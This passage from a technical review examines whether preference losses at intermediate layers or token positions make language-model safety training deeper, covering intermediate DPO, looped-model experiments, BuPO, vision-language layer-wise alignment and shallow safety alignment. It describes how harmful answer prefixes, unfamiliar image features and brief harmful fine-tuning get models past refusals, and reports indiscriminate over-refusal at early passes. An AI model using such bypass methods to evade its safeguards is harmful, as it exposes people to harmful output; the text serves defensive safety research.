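The most direct experiment is small and early. In August 2024 Atsushi Kojima, of the Japanese company Money Forward, proposed computing the DPO loss at selected middle layers in addition to the output. Kojima (2024), in *Intermediate direct preference optimization*, trained on

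$$\mathcal{L}=\gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}+(1-\gamma)\,\frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{k\in K}\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO},k},$$

where $K$ is the set of selected layers and $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO},k}$ is the DPO loss computed from the logits at layer $k$. With $\gamma=0.9$, the weights are those of the four-layer example. After training, the model writes its answers from the final layer as usual.

Kojima started from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, a chat model with 32 layers, and calls it the SFT model. Kojima trained it on UltraFeedback, a large set of answers rated by GPT-4, using rank-16 LoRA adapters on the attention and feed-forward matrices. The same output matrix, which the adapters did not change, converted the vectors of every selected layer into logits. Training could therefore reduce a middle layer's loss only by changing that layer's vectors, but changing their format would be enough. Kojima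 does not say whether the reference model's probabilities in $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO},k}$ come from layer $k$ or from the output. If they come from the output, the margin at layer $k$ would not start at zero, and part of the added loss would train layer $k$ to imitate the output.

GPT-4 compared the models' answers to 40 test prompts. The model with added losses at layers 11 and 22 beat the ordinary DPO model on 21 of them (52.5 per cent). A 95 per cent confidence interval for that win rate runs from about 37 to 67 per cent, so the added losses could have clearly improved the model, made no difference or done some harm. The result might be slightly better than it looks, because some of the other 19 comparisons may have been ties. If there were four ties, as in the same model's comparison with the SFT model, it would have won 21 and lost 15. Two equally good models would produce a gap at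 least that large about 40 per cent of the time.

Forty prompts are far too few to answer this question. If the true win rate is 55 per cent, a study needs nearly 800 comparisons without ties to have an 80 per cent chance of a significant result. Language models used as judges can also favour whichever answer comes first, and Kojima does not report judging each pair in both orders. Kojima also does not report repeating the training with different random seeds.

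### Which layers, and does it matter?

Kojima also compared six choices of layers, each time against the SFT model. The table converts his percentages into numbers of prompts.

| Layers with an added loss | Wins | Losses | Ties | Wins minus losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 21 | 11 | 8 | 10 |
| 16 | 20 | 11 | 9 | 9 |
| 22 | 24 | 6 | 10 | 18 |
| 11 and 22 | 27 | 9 | 4 | 18 |
| 16 and 22 | 27 | 9 | 4 | 18 |
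| 30 and 31 | 26 | 9 | 5 | 17 |

Kojima concludes that a loss closer to the output works better, that two layers work better than one, and that layers spread through the network work better than neighbouring ones near the output. The last conclusion rests on a difference of one prompt, 27 wins (67.5 per cent) against 26 (65 per cent). Two layers have no advantage over one if losses are subtracted from wins, because layer 22 alone lost fewer comparisons and tied more. A loss at layer 22 looked better than one at layer 11 or 16. If that difference is real, it is evidence against the idea that the benefit comes from introducing the preference early in the network. It would also match results from image classifiers, where the earliest auxiliary losses did the most harm.

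The run with layers 30 and 31 is close to being the control that moves the extra loss next to the output. If Kojima counted the layers from zero, layer 31 is the last one, and its loss duplicates the output loss. This run did almost as well as the best ones. The experiment therefore barely tests whether the position of the loss matters, and the weak evidence it provides fits regularisation, or no effect at all, better than deeper values.

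Kojima does not report how often ordinary DPO beat the SFT model, so the win rate of 67.5 per cent over the SFT model may be what any DPO run on these data would achieve. The run with layers 30 and 31 suggests that this is roughly the case.

The abstract attributes the win rates of 52.5 and 67.5 per cent to a model with an added loss at layer 22, but the results section and the tables attribute both to the model with losses at layers 11 and 22. They report that the model with a loss at layer 22 alone won 60 per cent of its comparisons with the SFT model. The tables are probably right, since they list each run separately. If so, the paper reports no comparison between ordinary DPO and the model with a loss at layer 22 alone.

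### The peak at layer 22

Kojima nevertheless examined that model's internal layers. At every layer $k$, he averaged $\log\sigma(m_k)$, the DPO loss with its sign reversed, over 30 test prompts. The average peaked at layer 22, where training had applied the added loss. It was also higher at the output than with ordinary DPO, and Kojima thinks this difference contributed to the better performance.

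The peak shows that the added loss had its intended effect at the layer where it acted. Readings just after layer 22 were worse, as in the peaked network of the four-layer example. This could be because later layers suppressed part of the preference, because normalisation shrank it, or because layer 22 adopted the format of the output matrix while the layers after it kept their own. If the later layers had built on the preference, we would expect the curve to keep rising after layer 22.

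The higher value at the output is more interesting because it was measured on new pairs and at the layer that produces the model's responses. It could come from a preference that starts deeper in the network, but a regulariser or slightly longer training would raise it too. It is also an average over only 30 prompts, so a single badly misranked pair, with $m=-6$, is enough to lower it by 0.2.

Probes would help decide between these explanations, and results for ordinary DPO are available for comparison. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, trained probes on every layer of three chat models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, before and after preference training on UltraFeedback. The probes used the vectors at the final token to predict which of two answers was preferred. They generally did best in the early-middle or middle-late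 layers. In two of the three models, ordinary DPO made the preference harder for a linear probe to detect.

Middle layers thus seem to hold much of the information before DPO begins, so an intermediate DPO loss may mainly change how they encode it. The loss might also prevent the decline that Sinha and colleagues observed. That would be a real change in the representation, though not necessarily in what the model uses.

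UltraFeedback covers instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and GPT-4 judged the general quality of the answers. Kojima did not test safety through refusals or attacks, and he did not train the models further to see whether the preference survived. His paper is evidence that one can add a DPO loss at a middle layer without obviously damaging the model, but it is hardly evidence about deeper values.

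### A larger test in looped models

Nobody seems to have replicated Kojima's experiment as of December 2026. The closest later test, *Safe at One Loop, Risky at Another* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026), does measure safety. The researchers used Ouro, a family of language models that run the same layers four times and can give an answer after each pass. After supervised fine-tuning, they trained one copy of each model with ordinary DPO at the fourth pass and another with the average of the DPO losses at all four passes, which they call LoopDPO. Both copies were trained on the same 73,907 preference pairs from a safety data set.

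The test prompts were harmful requests, either in plain form or reworked by three automated methods for bypassing safety training. The table shows the percentage of prompts that led to a harmful answer.

| Model | Training | Plain requests, fourth pass | Attacks, fourth pass | Attacks, average of all passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro 1.4B | Supervised only | 31.9 | 42.5 | 23.8 |
| Ouro 1.4B | DPO | 26.5 | 35.4 | 21.1 |
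| Ouro 1.4B | LoopDPO | 29.5 | 38.6 | 21.9 |
| Ouro 2.6B | Supervised only | 68.8 | 43.7 | 45.9 |
| Ouro 2.6B | DPO | 54.3 | 37.6 | 44.9 |
| Ouro 2.6B | LoopDPO | 63.7 | 42.6 | 45.2 |

The extra losses did not help, and at the fourth pass they made the results worse. LoopDPO falls between supervised training and ordinary DPO in every column, as one would expect from a weaker form of DPO. This is probably because the loss at the fourth pass had a weight of only 0.25, whereas Kojima gave the output a weight of 0.9. Wang and colleagues did not try other weights, so the experiment doesn't rule out a benefit from a small added loss. Ordinary DPO improved the average over all passes by only 1 to 3 points, so a better version had little gain to build on. And since all four passes share their weights, the result may not apply to a model with separate layers.

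The smaller model also became less resistant to attacks at later passes. After ordinary DPO, attacks succeeded in 2.7 per cent of cases at the second pass, 26.9 per cent at the third and 35.4 per cent at the fourth. LoopDPO applies a loss directly at each pass, but the success rate still rose, from 3.2 per cent to 26.0 and then 38.6 per cent.

But the low figure at the second pass was due in large part to indiscriminate refusal. At that pass the DPO model also refused 63 per cent of a set of harmless prompts that merely sound dangerous, compared with under 2 per cent at the fourth. The change in later passes was therefore partly an improvement. A high preference margin at an early layer could likewise reflect indiscriminate refusal.

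Wang and colleagues then built a more elaborate method, SafeBridge, which cut the average success rate of attacks to 4.6 per cent for the smaller model and 9.9 per cent for the larger. It gives each pass after the first a few parameters of its own and feeds the state from the second pass directly into later ones. It also adds a loss based on safety labels for each answer, and a penalty for becoming less safe from one pass to the next. When the direct link was removed, safe answers turned harmful at the next pass in 7.2 per cent of cases, up from 1.8 per cent. In terms of the four-layer example, the link and the penalty act on how later steps use an earlier signal, which a plain loss at each step does not constrain.

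The safety labels mattered most. With SafeBridge, one set of attacks on the smaller model succeeded 4.4 per cent of the time when training used the labels and 20.8 per cent when it didn't. In 32,656 of the training pairs, or 44 per cent, both answers were unsafe. On those pairs, DPO only teaches a model to prefer one unsafe answer to another, and applying the same loss at more steps teaches it the same preference again.

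## Reinforcement learning on intermediate layers

Unlike DPO, reinforcement learning can treat every answer to a prompt as a failure, because a program or a reward model scores each answer separately. In December 2025, Tan and colleagues introduced *Bottom-up Policy Optimization* (BuPO), which applies reinforcement learning to the word predictions of an intermediate layer. Their results are the best direct evidence so far that a loss at an early layer changes what that layer represents. But they rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems, so the results provide little evidence about values. A second experiment, with models that read images, does concern safety, though the intermediate layers have a very different role in it.

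### Rewarding a layer's predictions

BuPO builds on *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a standard method for training models to reason. The model answers each problem eight times, and a program gives each answer a reward $R_i$ of 1 if the result is right and 0 if it is wrong. The *advantage* of an answer compares its reward with those of the whole group:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}.$$

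If two of the eight answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer has one of −0.58. GRPO raises the probability of the tokens in the right answers and lowers it for those in the wrong ones. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

In its first phase, BuPO does this at a single intermediate layer. Tan and colleagues turn the vector at layer $\ell$ into a policy, $\pi_\ell=\mathrm{softmax}(h_\ell W_U)$, and maximise

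$$\mathcal{J}_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_t\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},0.8,1.2)\,\hat A_i\big)\right],\qquad \rho_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\ell(y_{i,t})}{\pi_{\ell,\mathrm{old}}(y_{i,t})}.$$

Here $G$ is the number of answers in the group, $|y_i|$ is the length of answer $i$ in tokens, and $y_{i,t}$ is its $t$-th token. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the layer's current probability for that token divided by its probability before the update. Clipping the ratio limits how far one update can go. For example, if layer 6 gave a token in a correct answer a probability of 0.010 before the update, the objective stops rewarding increases beyond 0.012.

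After $s$ steps, training switches to ordinary GRPO at the output:

$$\mathcal{J}_{\mathrm{BuPO}}=\begin{cases}\mathcal{J}_\ell & \text{for the first } s \text{ steps},\\ \mathcal{J}_{\mathrm{GRPO}} & \text{afterwards.}\end{cases}$$

The two objectives are used in separate phases, whereas Kojima's intermediate DPO added its losses together at every step. In the first phase, the whole model still generates the answers, so layer $\ell$ is trained on tokens produced from the last layer's output. Only layers 1 to $\ell$ and the unembedding matrix change in this phase.

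### A short first phase helps and a longer one ruins the model

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 36 layers, for 30 steps at layer 6 and then with GRPO. It averaged 58.51 per cent on four sets of mathematics problems, mostly from competitions, compared with 55.08 after GRPO alone and 47.44 before training. When they repeated both methods with three random seeds, the average gain over GRPO was 3.77 points, so the improvement is probably not due to chance.

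With 50 steps in the first phase, the final average fell to 42.11, below the model's average before any training. With 70 steps, it fell to 9.89. A full run on this model takes 300 steps, so the second phase presumably still had 230 steps, but they did not repair the damage.

The likely cause is that training changes the vectors that layers 7 to 36 receive but not the layers themselves. It also changes the unembedding matrix, which directly affects the final predictions. When Tan and colleagues trained layer 6 alone for longer, the whole model became worse at predicting text. Early classifiers in ResNets caused a much milder version of this conflict.

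The short phase may help because it makes the final layer's predictions more varied at first, so GRPO starts from a model that generates a wider range of solutions and has more successes to reinforce. Tan and colleagues also see this wider exploration as part of the benefit. This would be an improvement in optimisation that has little to do with what layer 6 represents, and another way of adding variety might achieve it too.

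### Does it matter which layer?

To choose the layer, Tan and colleagues measured the *entropy* of each layer's predictions, which is high when the probability is spread over many tokens. In Qwen3-4B, the feed-forward networks raise the entropy up to layer 6, leave it nearly unchanged from there to layer 26 and lower it after that. They chose the last layer at which the feed-forward network raises the entropy. In two models based on Llama, that layer lies within two layers of the top. They also tried other layers, and the table shows the average accuracy in per cent, with the layer in brackets.

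| Model | Before training | GRPO alone | Early layer first | Middle layer first | Layer near the output first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 47.44 | 55.08 | 58.51 (6) | 57.98 (26) | 58.34 (35) |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.49 | 64.23 | 66.36 (6) | 53.56 (21) | 60.66 (35) |
| OctoThinker-3B (Llama) | 1.68 | 18.58 | 4.43 (6) | 6.89 (16) | 19.59 (26) |
| OctoThinker-8B (Llama) | 3.75 | 24.11 | 4.27 (6) | 4.03 (16) | 27.79 (30) |

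On Qwen3-4B, the choice of layer makes almost no difference. A reward at layer 35, the next to last, helps about as much as one at layer 6, so the gain does not seem to depend on moving anything into the early layers. We'd expect this from regularisation or better exploration.

The larger Qwen model supports the other reading better, since layer 6 beats layer 35 by almost six points. But the results don't fit a general rule that earlier is better, because the middle layer does worst and, on the Llama models, only the layers near the output help. Most wrong choices of layer also leave the model worse than GRPO alone, so choosing the right one seems to be largely about avoiding damage.

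Tan and colleagues also ran a control that is close to an ordinary regulariser. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO at the output only, but gave the layers above layer 6 a tenth of the normal learning rate. This model averaged 58.12, achieving about nine tenths of BuPO's gain over GRPO without any reward at an intermediate layer. Tan and colleagues instead stress that BuPO still scored higher. On OctoThinker-3B, the control scored 17.95, below GRPO, although there it slowed only the top layers.

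Another control froze layers up to 6, and Qwen3-4B scored 55.65, slightly above ordinary GRPO, so GRPO can apparently work without changing those layers. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) reports a similar result for vision-language models. Freezing the late layers during reinforcement learning eliminated its benefits, while freezing the early ones gave better results than ordinary training. A reward at layer 6 therefore does intervene on layer depth, because it changes layers that ordinary reinforcement learning can leave alone, but it is not clear that changing them is useful.

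### What changed at layer 6

As Tan and colleagues trained layer 6, its vectors became increasingly similar to those of the final layers. They call this "feature refinement" and think the early layers were acquiring higher-level features for reasoning. Kojima had shown only that the intermediate loss improved at the layer where it was applied, whereas Tan and colleagues compared the vectors themselves and showed that the representation changed.

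It does not show what changed in the layer. The reward at layer 6 passes through the unembedding matrix, so the layer may only have taken on the format of the output, without holding any more information about which solution is right. I find it hard to believe that six layers out of 36 learned in a few dozen training steps to do most of the computation needed to solve competition mathematics problems.

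The resemblance also seems to have been limited. Layer 6's word predictions stayed close to those of later layers at first, but diverged again with longer training. These measurements come from runs that trained only layer 6, so we don't know whether the resemblance lasts through the second phase. Checking this would be easy and would provide a small test of persistence. A better test of content would be to fit a detached head to layer 6 before and after training and compare how accurately each head separates right solutions from wrong ones.

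Tan and colleagues leave out layer normalisation when they read the intermediate layer. When they put it back, Qwen3-4B's average dropped to about 56.8, and Qwen3-8B's to about 64.0, slightly below GRPO alone. Without normalisation, a layer can make its predictions more confident by lengthening its vector. If part of the benefit comes from this change of scale, that again suggests that the method makes optimisation easier.

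### From mathematics to values

A mathematics reward suits this kind of experiment because a program can check the answer, so the model cannot raise its score by sounding agreeable. But the model can still raise its score without reasoning any better. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that short reinforcement learning runs mainly make answers easier for the grading program to extract. The internal features that grew along with the reward mostly responded to paragraph breaks, new lines and other formatting. The OctoThinker models began with almost no correct answers, so learning to present an answer properly may account for much of their progress.

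BuPO's gains carried over to other subjects. On seven further tests, including science questions and programming, Qwen3-4B averaged 60.62 per cent with BuPO against 58.79 with GRPO, and Qwen3-8B averaged 64.48 against 63.86. A regulariser could also produce these gains in ability on new tasks. None of the tests measures how the model chooses between a value and a surface feature, whether it refuses a harmful request, or whether it keeps a preference through later training.

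One could replace the mathematics reward with the score of a reward model trained on human preferences. It is unclear whether layer 6 would respond the same way, because a preference may depend on the tone or consequences of a whole answer, whereas a right solution differs from a wrong one in identifiable tokens.

### Rewarding every pass of a looped model

A related method for looped models had a large reported success, followed by an equally large failure. Williams and Tureci (2026), in *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome*, replaced the last pass's log-probability in the training objective with a weighted sum over all passes,

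$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\omega_t\,\log P^{(t)}(y_j)\,\hat A,\qquad \sum_t\omega_t=1,$$

where $P^{(t)}(y_j)$ is the probability that pass $t$ gives to token $j$ of the answer. They trained Ouro models, as in the LoopDPO experiment. Compared with GRPO, the average on four mathematics tests rose by 5.8 points for the 1.4B model and 10.9 points for the 2.6B model.

In *Beyond the Last Loop*, Zhang (November 2026) ran the released code on the smaller model with different training problems. This training lowered the average score on five tests from 61.15 to 50.16 per cent, while GRPO raised it to 62.32 per cent. The entropy of the first pass's predictions fell to 23 per cent of its initial value. Zhang attributes the failure to training the early passes on tokens that the last pass chose. BuPO similarly trains an intermediate layer on tokens that the final layer chose.

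Different limits on answer length may explain much of the conflict. Williams and Tureci allowed at most 3,072 tokens, and Zhang allowed 16,384. The same untrained model scored 16.7 per cent on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination problems under the shorter limit and 45.4 per cent under the longer one. Williams and Tureci's method shortens answers, which they consider its main advantage, and a model that writes less will more often finish within a short limit. Zhang's result isn't conclusive either, because it comes from a single seed and a paper that proposes a rival method. But it fits the finding from recursive puzzle solvers that losses at every step mostly teach a network to reach its answer sooner.

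Zhang's own method applies its loss only to the last pass and pushes that pass's predictions further from those of the first. It scored 64.20. If this result holds up, the difference between early and late predictions is useful to the model, and training both on the same tokens may remove it.

### Image features from an unfamiliar layer

*Layer-wise Alignment* (Bachu, Shayegani and colleagues, ICML 2025) studied safety in *vision-language models*, which answer questions about images. Its main example, LLaVA-1.5, has three parts. A 24-layer image encoder turns the picture into vectors, a small network converts these into input for a language model, and the 32-layer language model writes the answer. The vectors normally come from the encoder's second-to-last layer.

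The researchers instead fed the model features from other layers of the encoder. They paired harmless pictures, such as a city skyline, with harmful written requests. The model then often gave harmful answers to requests that it refused, with the same wording, when it received its usual features.

To fix this, they trained the model with *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), the algorithm from which GRPO takes its clipping. For a chosen encoder layer $\ell$, the language model receives that layer's features $e_\ell$ and a harmful request, and writes an answer. A reward model scores the answer, and the usual KL penalty applies. Training changes only rank-8 adapters in the language model. The table shows the percentage of answers that an automatic classifier labelled harmful, before and after training.

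| Test prompts | Encoder layers 1–8 | Layers 9–16 | Layers 17–24 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out prompts from the same collection as the training prompts | 53.8 → 18.4 | 49.3 → 9.6 | 48.6 → 3.5 | 50.6 → 10.5 |
| Ten other requests, each with ten pictures | 75.4 → 45.2 | 70.0 → 47.5 | 48.5 → 21.3 | 64.6 → 38.0 |
| A standard set of harmful requests with photographs | 83.3 → 67.9 | 53.5 → 37.8 | 51.2 → 21.6 | 62.7 → 42.4 |

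The improvement seems real, because three people who rated answers without knowing which model wrote them also found far fewer harmful ones, with the average on the ten-request set falling from 50.2 to 16.7 per cent. Accuracy on ordinary questions about pictures hardly changed, going from 48.7 to 48.2 per cent. On 150 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, the refusal rate fell slightly, from 4.7 to 4.0 per cent, so the model did not become safer by refusing everything. Supervised fine-tuning reduced harmful answers on the ten-request set only from 64.6 to 55.1 per cent, whereas PPO reduced them to 38.0.

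But this is not deep supervision, because the image encoder, including its intermediate layers, stays frozen and the loss is applied only at the language model's output. "Layer-wise" refers to which encoder layer the input comes from. In the theoretical analysis by Bachu and colleagues, the image features are part of the situation in which the model acts, so choosing another encoder layer is like giving the model another kind of picture.

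The experiment therefore shows the effect of training on more kinds of input. Bachu and colleagues attribute the weakness to features that were absent from the model's safety training. The accuracy on ordinary questions supports this. The model answered about 25 per cent correctly with features from encoder layers 1 to 8, against 74 per cent with those from layers 17 to 24, so it must have been largely unable to use the early features. Its refusals apparently depended on receiving familiar vectors alongside the request, even when those vectors had no bearing on whether the request was harmful.

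The results on different prompts also suggest coverage, since harmful answers fell by about four fifths on prompts from the training collection but by only about two fifths and one third on the other sets. Bachu and colleagues repaired the layers one at a time and left a joint repair for future work because they feared it might weaken the protection at each layer. The most informative test would be to train the model on features from layer 12 and then try it with those from layer 18. If it still refused, it would have learned something more general than how to handle features from layer 12.

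Even so, Bachu and colleagues train the part of the network that receives a chosen layer's output, while BuPO's first phase and a plain intermediate preference loss change only the layers up to the chosen one. To make a language model's later layers rely on an early preference, an experimenter may have to train them as well, for instance by varying the vectors they receive and rewarding safe answers at the end. Such training would resemble data augmentation, and so be a form of regularisation, but it could still make refusals less dependent on familiar internal vectors.

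## Safety tuning and the first few output tokens

A text-only model's refusals can depend on familiar words, much as a vision-language model's refusals depend on familiar vectors. Qi and colleagues found that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer, a pattern they call *shallow safety alignment*. If the model gets past those tokens without refusing, it continues much as a model without safety training would. One of their remedies was the recovery training described earlier, in which the model learns to follow a harmful beginning with a refusal. They studied Llama 2 and Gemma, but newer models have much the same weakness.

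### A few words are enough

Chat models open their refusals in very few ways. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1 per cent of its answers to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Qi and colleagues put such openings at the start of answers by the base models, which had no safety training, and let the models continue. The table shows the percentage of answers that GPT-4 judged harmful.

| Supplied opening | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
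|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 85.4 |
| "I cannot" | 16.4 | 8.7 |
| "I apologize" | 14.4 | 14.1 |
| "I am unable" | 8.1 | 3.9 |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1 | 1.0 |

The chat versions gave harmful answers in 0 and 2.1 per cent of cases without any supplied opening, so a base model given the best opening is nearly as safe. Base models learn from ordinary text in pretraining that people who apologise and decline rarely go on to comply, so safety training only has to make that kind of opening likely.

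To see whether it does much more than that, Qi and colleagues took a harmful answer to each request and compared the chat and base models' predictions at every position $k$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{aligned}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\,\big\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\big).$$

The divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later. Low divergence later in the answer is not conclusive, because the next word of a fluent sentence may be easy for both models to predict. But it fits the earlier result that the chat model often continues a harmful answer once one has begun.

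This also makes safety training quick to remove. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers, the share of harmful answers on the test set rose from 1.5 per cent to 22.4 after two gradient steps, 76.4 after four and 87.9 after six. The chat model had assigned very low probabilities to the harmful openings, so the loss and gradients were largest at the first tokens, and the predictions there changed most.

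### Why training leaves the later tokens alone

The probability of a harmful answer $h$ is a product,

$$\pi(h\mid x)=\pi(h_1\mid x)\;\pi(h_{>1}\mid x,h_1),$$

and training can make it small by changing only the first factor. Suppose the probability of the first token falls from 0.5 to 0.0005. The whole answer becomes 1,000 times less likely, which adds 6.9 to the preference margin. With $\beta=1$, that alone brings the DPO loss for the pair down to 0.001, although the model would still write the rest of the answer if someone supplied the first token. An intermediate preference loss has the same loophole.

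Safety training rarely includes answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. In supervised fine-tuning, people write the example answers, and nobody naturally writes one that begins with harmful instructions and then refuses. In RLHF, the reward model scores answers generated by the model being trained. Once that model nearly always opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful beginning, so the reward hardly affects what would follow one.

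*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds an explanation based on gradients. The slope of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's probability. If a base model gives "I" a probability of 0.02 at the start of an answer, training pushes that logit up with a strength of 0.98. If it gives "request" a probability of 0.95 after "I cannot fulfil your", the strength is only 0.05. Lyu and colleagues prove that, under supervised fine-tuning or DPO, tokens that the base model already predicts with near certainty contribute little to the gradient, and their probabilities change little in training. This applies to the later tokens of both refusals and harmful answers.

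I think this is only part of the explanation. The theorem assumes probabilities close to 1, but Lyu and colleagues found they levelled off around 0.5 in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. At 0.5, a later token still gets half the maximum push, and an answer has many more late tokens than early ones. The theorem also requires smaller steps for longer training, which limits how far the model can move in total.

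Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, also attribute the pattern to weak gradients, partly because they argue that later tokens have longer chains of computation behind them. That argument is less convincing, since a transformer sends every position through the same number of layers. But their measurements confirm the pattern on a newer model. For Llama 3.1 8B, the divergence between the chat and base versions fell from about 1.8 at the first tokens to about 0.5 later.

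### Training a model to recover

Recovery training supplies the missing cases. For a request $x$ with a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$, Qi and colleagues minimised

$$-\log\pi_\theta\big(r\mid x,h_{\le k}\big),$$

where $h_{\le k}$ is the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer. They set $k$ to zero half the time and otherwise drew it at random from 1 to 100. These examples had a weight of 0.2 in the loss. The harmless conversations made up the rest, with the model's own earlier answers as targets.

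The divergence from the base model rose at later tokens, but as Qi and colleagues point out, this does not show whether the model moved in a safer direction. Their attack tests show that it did. The success rate of automatically optimised prompts fell from 65.6 to 19.0 per cent on one test set and from 36.5 to 18.4 per cent on another. When the model was sampled repeatedly under different settings, the share of requests that produced a harmful answer fell from 84.3 to 1.0 per cent on one set and from 54.9 to 11.3 per cent on another. Against a fixed competitor, the model's win rate for helpfulness fell only from 51.8 to 49.5 per cent.

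The order of the training data may also affect token depth. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) uses a directional measure, which is how much alignment lowers the model's log-probability for each token of an unsafe answer. At positions 20 to 100, the average drop was 3.3 after baseline training and 9.0 after training in stages. If the logarithms are natural, a typical unsafe token became about 27 times less likely after baseline training and about 8,000 times less likely after training in stages.

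A model may also learn to recover only at the positions covered in training. Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on recovery examples and tested it with harmful passages of 25 to 100 tokens. The model continued harmfully in 3.8 to 20.9 per cent of cases, depending on the length, when the passage came at the start of the answer, and in 18.4 to 34.3 per cent when it came in the middle of an answer that had begun as a refusal. Further training on plain refusals left both rates above 75 per cent. They then trained with passages at many positions, choosing those from which the model was most likely to continue harmfully. This cut failures in the middle of an answer to between 2.7 and 5.9 per cent, but did not improve on ordinary recovery training for passages at the start. The benefit depends a lot on which cases the training covers, as it did for vision-language models with unfamiliar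 image features.

### A penalty on changing the first tokens

The other remedy from Qi and colleagues applies when someone fine-tunes a chat model for a new purpose. It replaces the usual loss with

$$-\sum_t \frac{2}{\beta_t}\log\sigma\!\left(\beta_t\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{aligned}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right),$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{aligned}}$ is the chat model before the new training. At the start, every token has the same gradient as in ordinary fine-tuning. As a token becomes more likely than it was in the original model, its gradient shrinks, and a larger $\beta_t$ makes it shrink faster. For a token that has become 7.4 times as likely, the gradient falls to 90 per cent of its ordinary size if $\beta_t$ is 0.1, and to under 4 per cent if $\beta_t$ is 2. An opening with a probability of one in a million therefore stays very unlikely. Qi and colleagues set $\beta_t$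 to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest.

They also tested whether it matters which tokens the penalty protects. The table gives results for Llama-2-7B-Chat as percentages. The second kind of harmful training teaches the model that it is completely obedient.

| Loss in the new training | Harmful answers after 100 harmful examples | Harmful answers after obedience training | Maths accuracy after harmless maths training |
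|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.9 | 79.5 | 41.7 |
| Penalty mainly on the first five tokens | 4.6 | 8.1 | 37.4 |
| Weak penalty on all tokens ($\beta_t=0.1$) | 86.2 | 41.6 | 39.4 |
| Strong penalty on all tokens ($\beta_t=2$) | 0.5 | 3.4 | 2.1 |

A strong penalty on every token keeps the model safe, but maths training then brings little improvement over the original accuracy of 25.5 per cent. Applying the penalty mainly to the first five tokens preserves most of the safety and most of the maths improvement. This is good evidence that much of the effect of safety training is concentrated in those tokens.

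The results also depend on increasing the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps, because the penalty has no effect until training has changed the model. Without this warm-up, training on the harmful examples led to harmful answers in 29.1 per cent of cases instead of 4.6, and the obedience training did so in 69.6 per cent instead of 8.1.

Increasing the learning rate gradually also helps when the training data are harmless. In an appendix, Qi and colleagues report that ten steps of training on dialogue summaries raised the rate of harmful answers from 1.5 to 22.1 per cent, and the full training raised it to 23.4 per cent. They suggest that chat models assign very high probability to friendly openings such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", which the new data lack, and that the large corrections at those positions may damage the refusals too. Consistent with this, a gradual increase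 in the learning rate, without any penalty, reduced the final rate to 3.8 per cent. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that purely harmless examples can still compromise the safety of instruction-tuned models.

The penalty restricts later training and does not make the safety training itself more persistent. It therefore suits a company that fine-tunes models for its customers, but someone who has the weights can use the ordinary loss instead. Combining the penalty with recovery training brought no consistent further improvement.

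### Later tokens are not earlier layers

Recovery examples add supervision at later tokens, and the penalty protects the early ones, but both methods apply the loss at the output layer. An intermediate preference loss is applied at an earlier layer.

Token depth can therefore occur without layer depth, and vice versa. A model could learn to recover at the fiftieth token by changing only its last few layers. It could also form a preference at layer 10 while processing the request, use it to write "I cannot", but not use it once a harmful answer has begun. No published experiment seems to have shown that either kind of depth produces the other. Kojima did not measure how his intermediate loss affected different token positions, and Qi and colleagues compared models only at the output.

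Layer depth could help in at least one way. When a transformer computes layer 11 for a later token, attention can use the output of layer 10 at earlier positions, but not the output of layer 31. If a judgement of the request first appears at layer 31 of 32, only layer 32 can use it directly for later tokens. An intermediate loss that moved the judgement to layer 10 would make it available to the 22 layers above.

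To test this, one could train four models, one for each combination of including or omitting recovery examples and an intermediate preference loss. If the intermediate loss alone made the model refuse after a harmful beginning, then training intermediate layers would have extended safety past the first few output tokens. If recovery examples alone made patches from lower layers effective, then training the model to recover would have extended safety to lower layers.

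### Harmfulness stays readable throughout an answer

Research on newer models suggests that they still have the information needed to refuse later in a response. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested models from several families on responses that began with up to 2,500 harmful tokens. On one standard set of harmful requests, 25 such tokens cut refusal rates from nearly 100 per cent to below 10 per cent, including for OpenAI's gpt-oss. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 held up better, but refused less than 25 per cent of the time after 100 tokens. Models with recovery training also refused less often as the harmful beginning grew longer, falling to about 40 per cent after 500 tokens.

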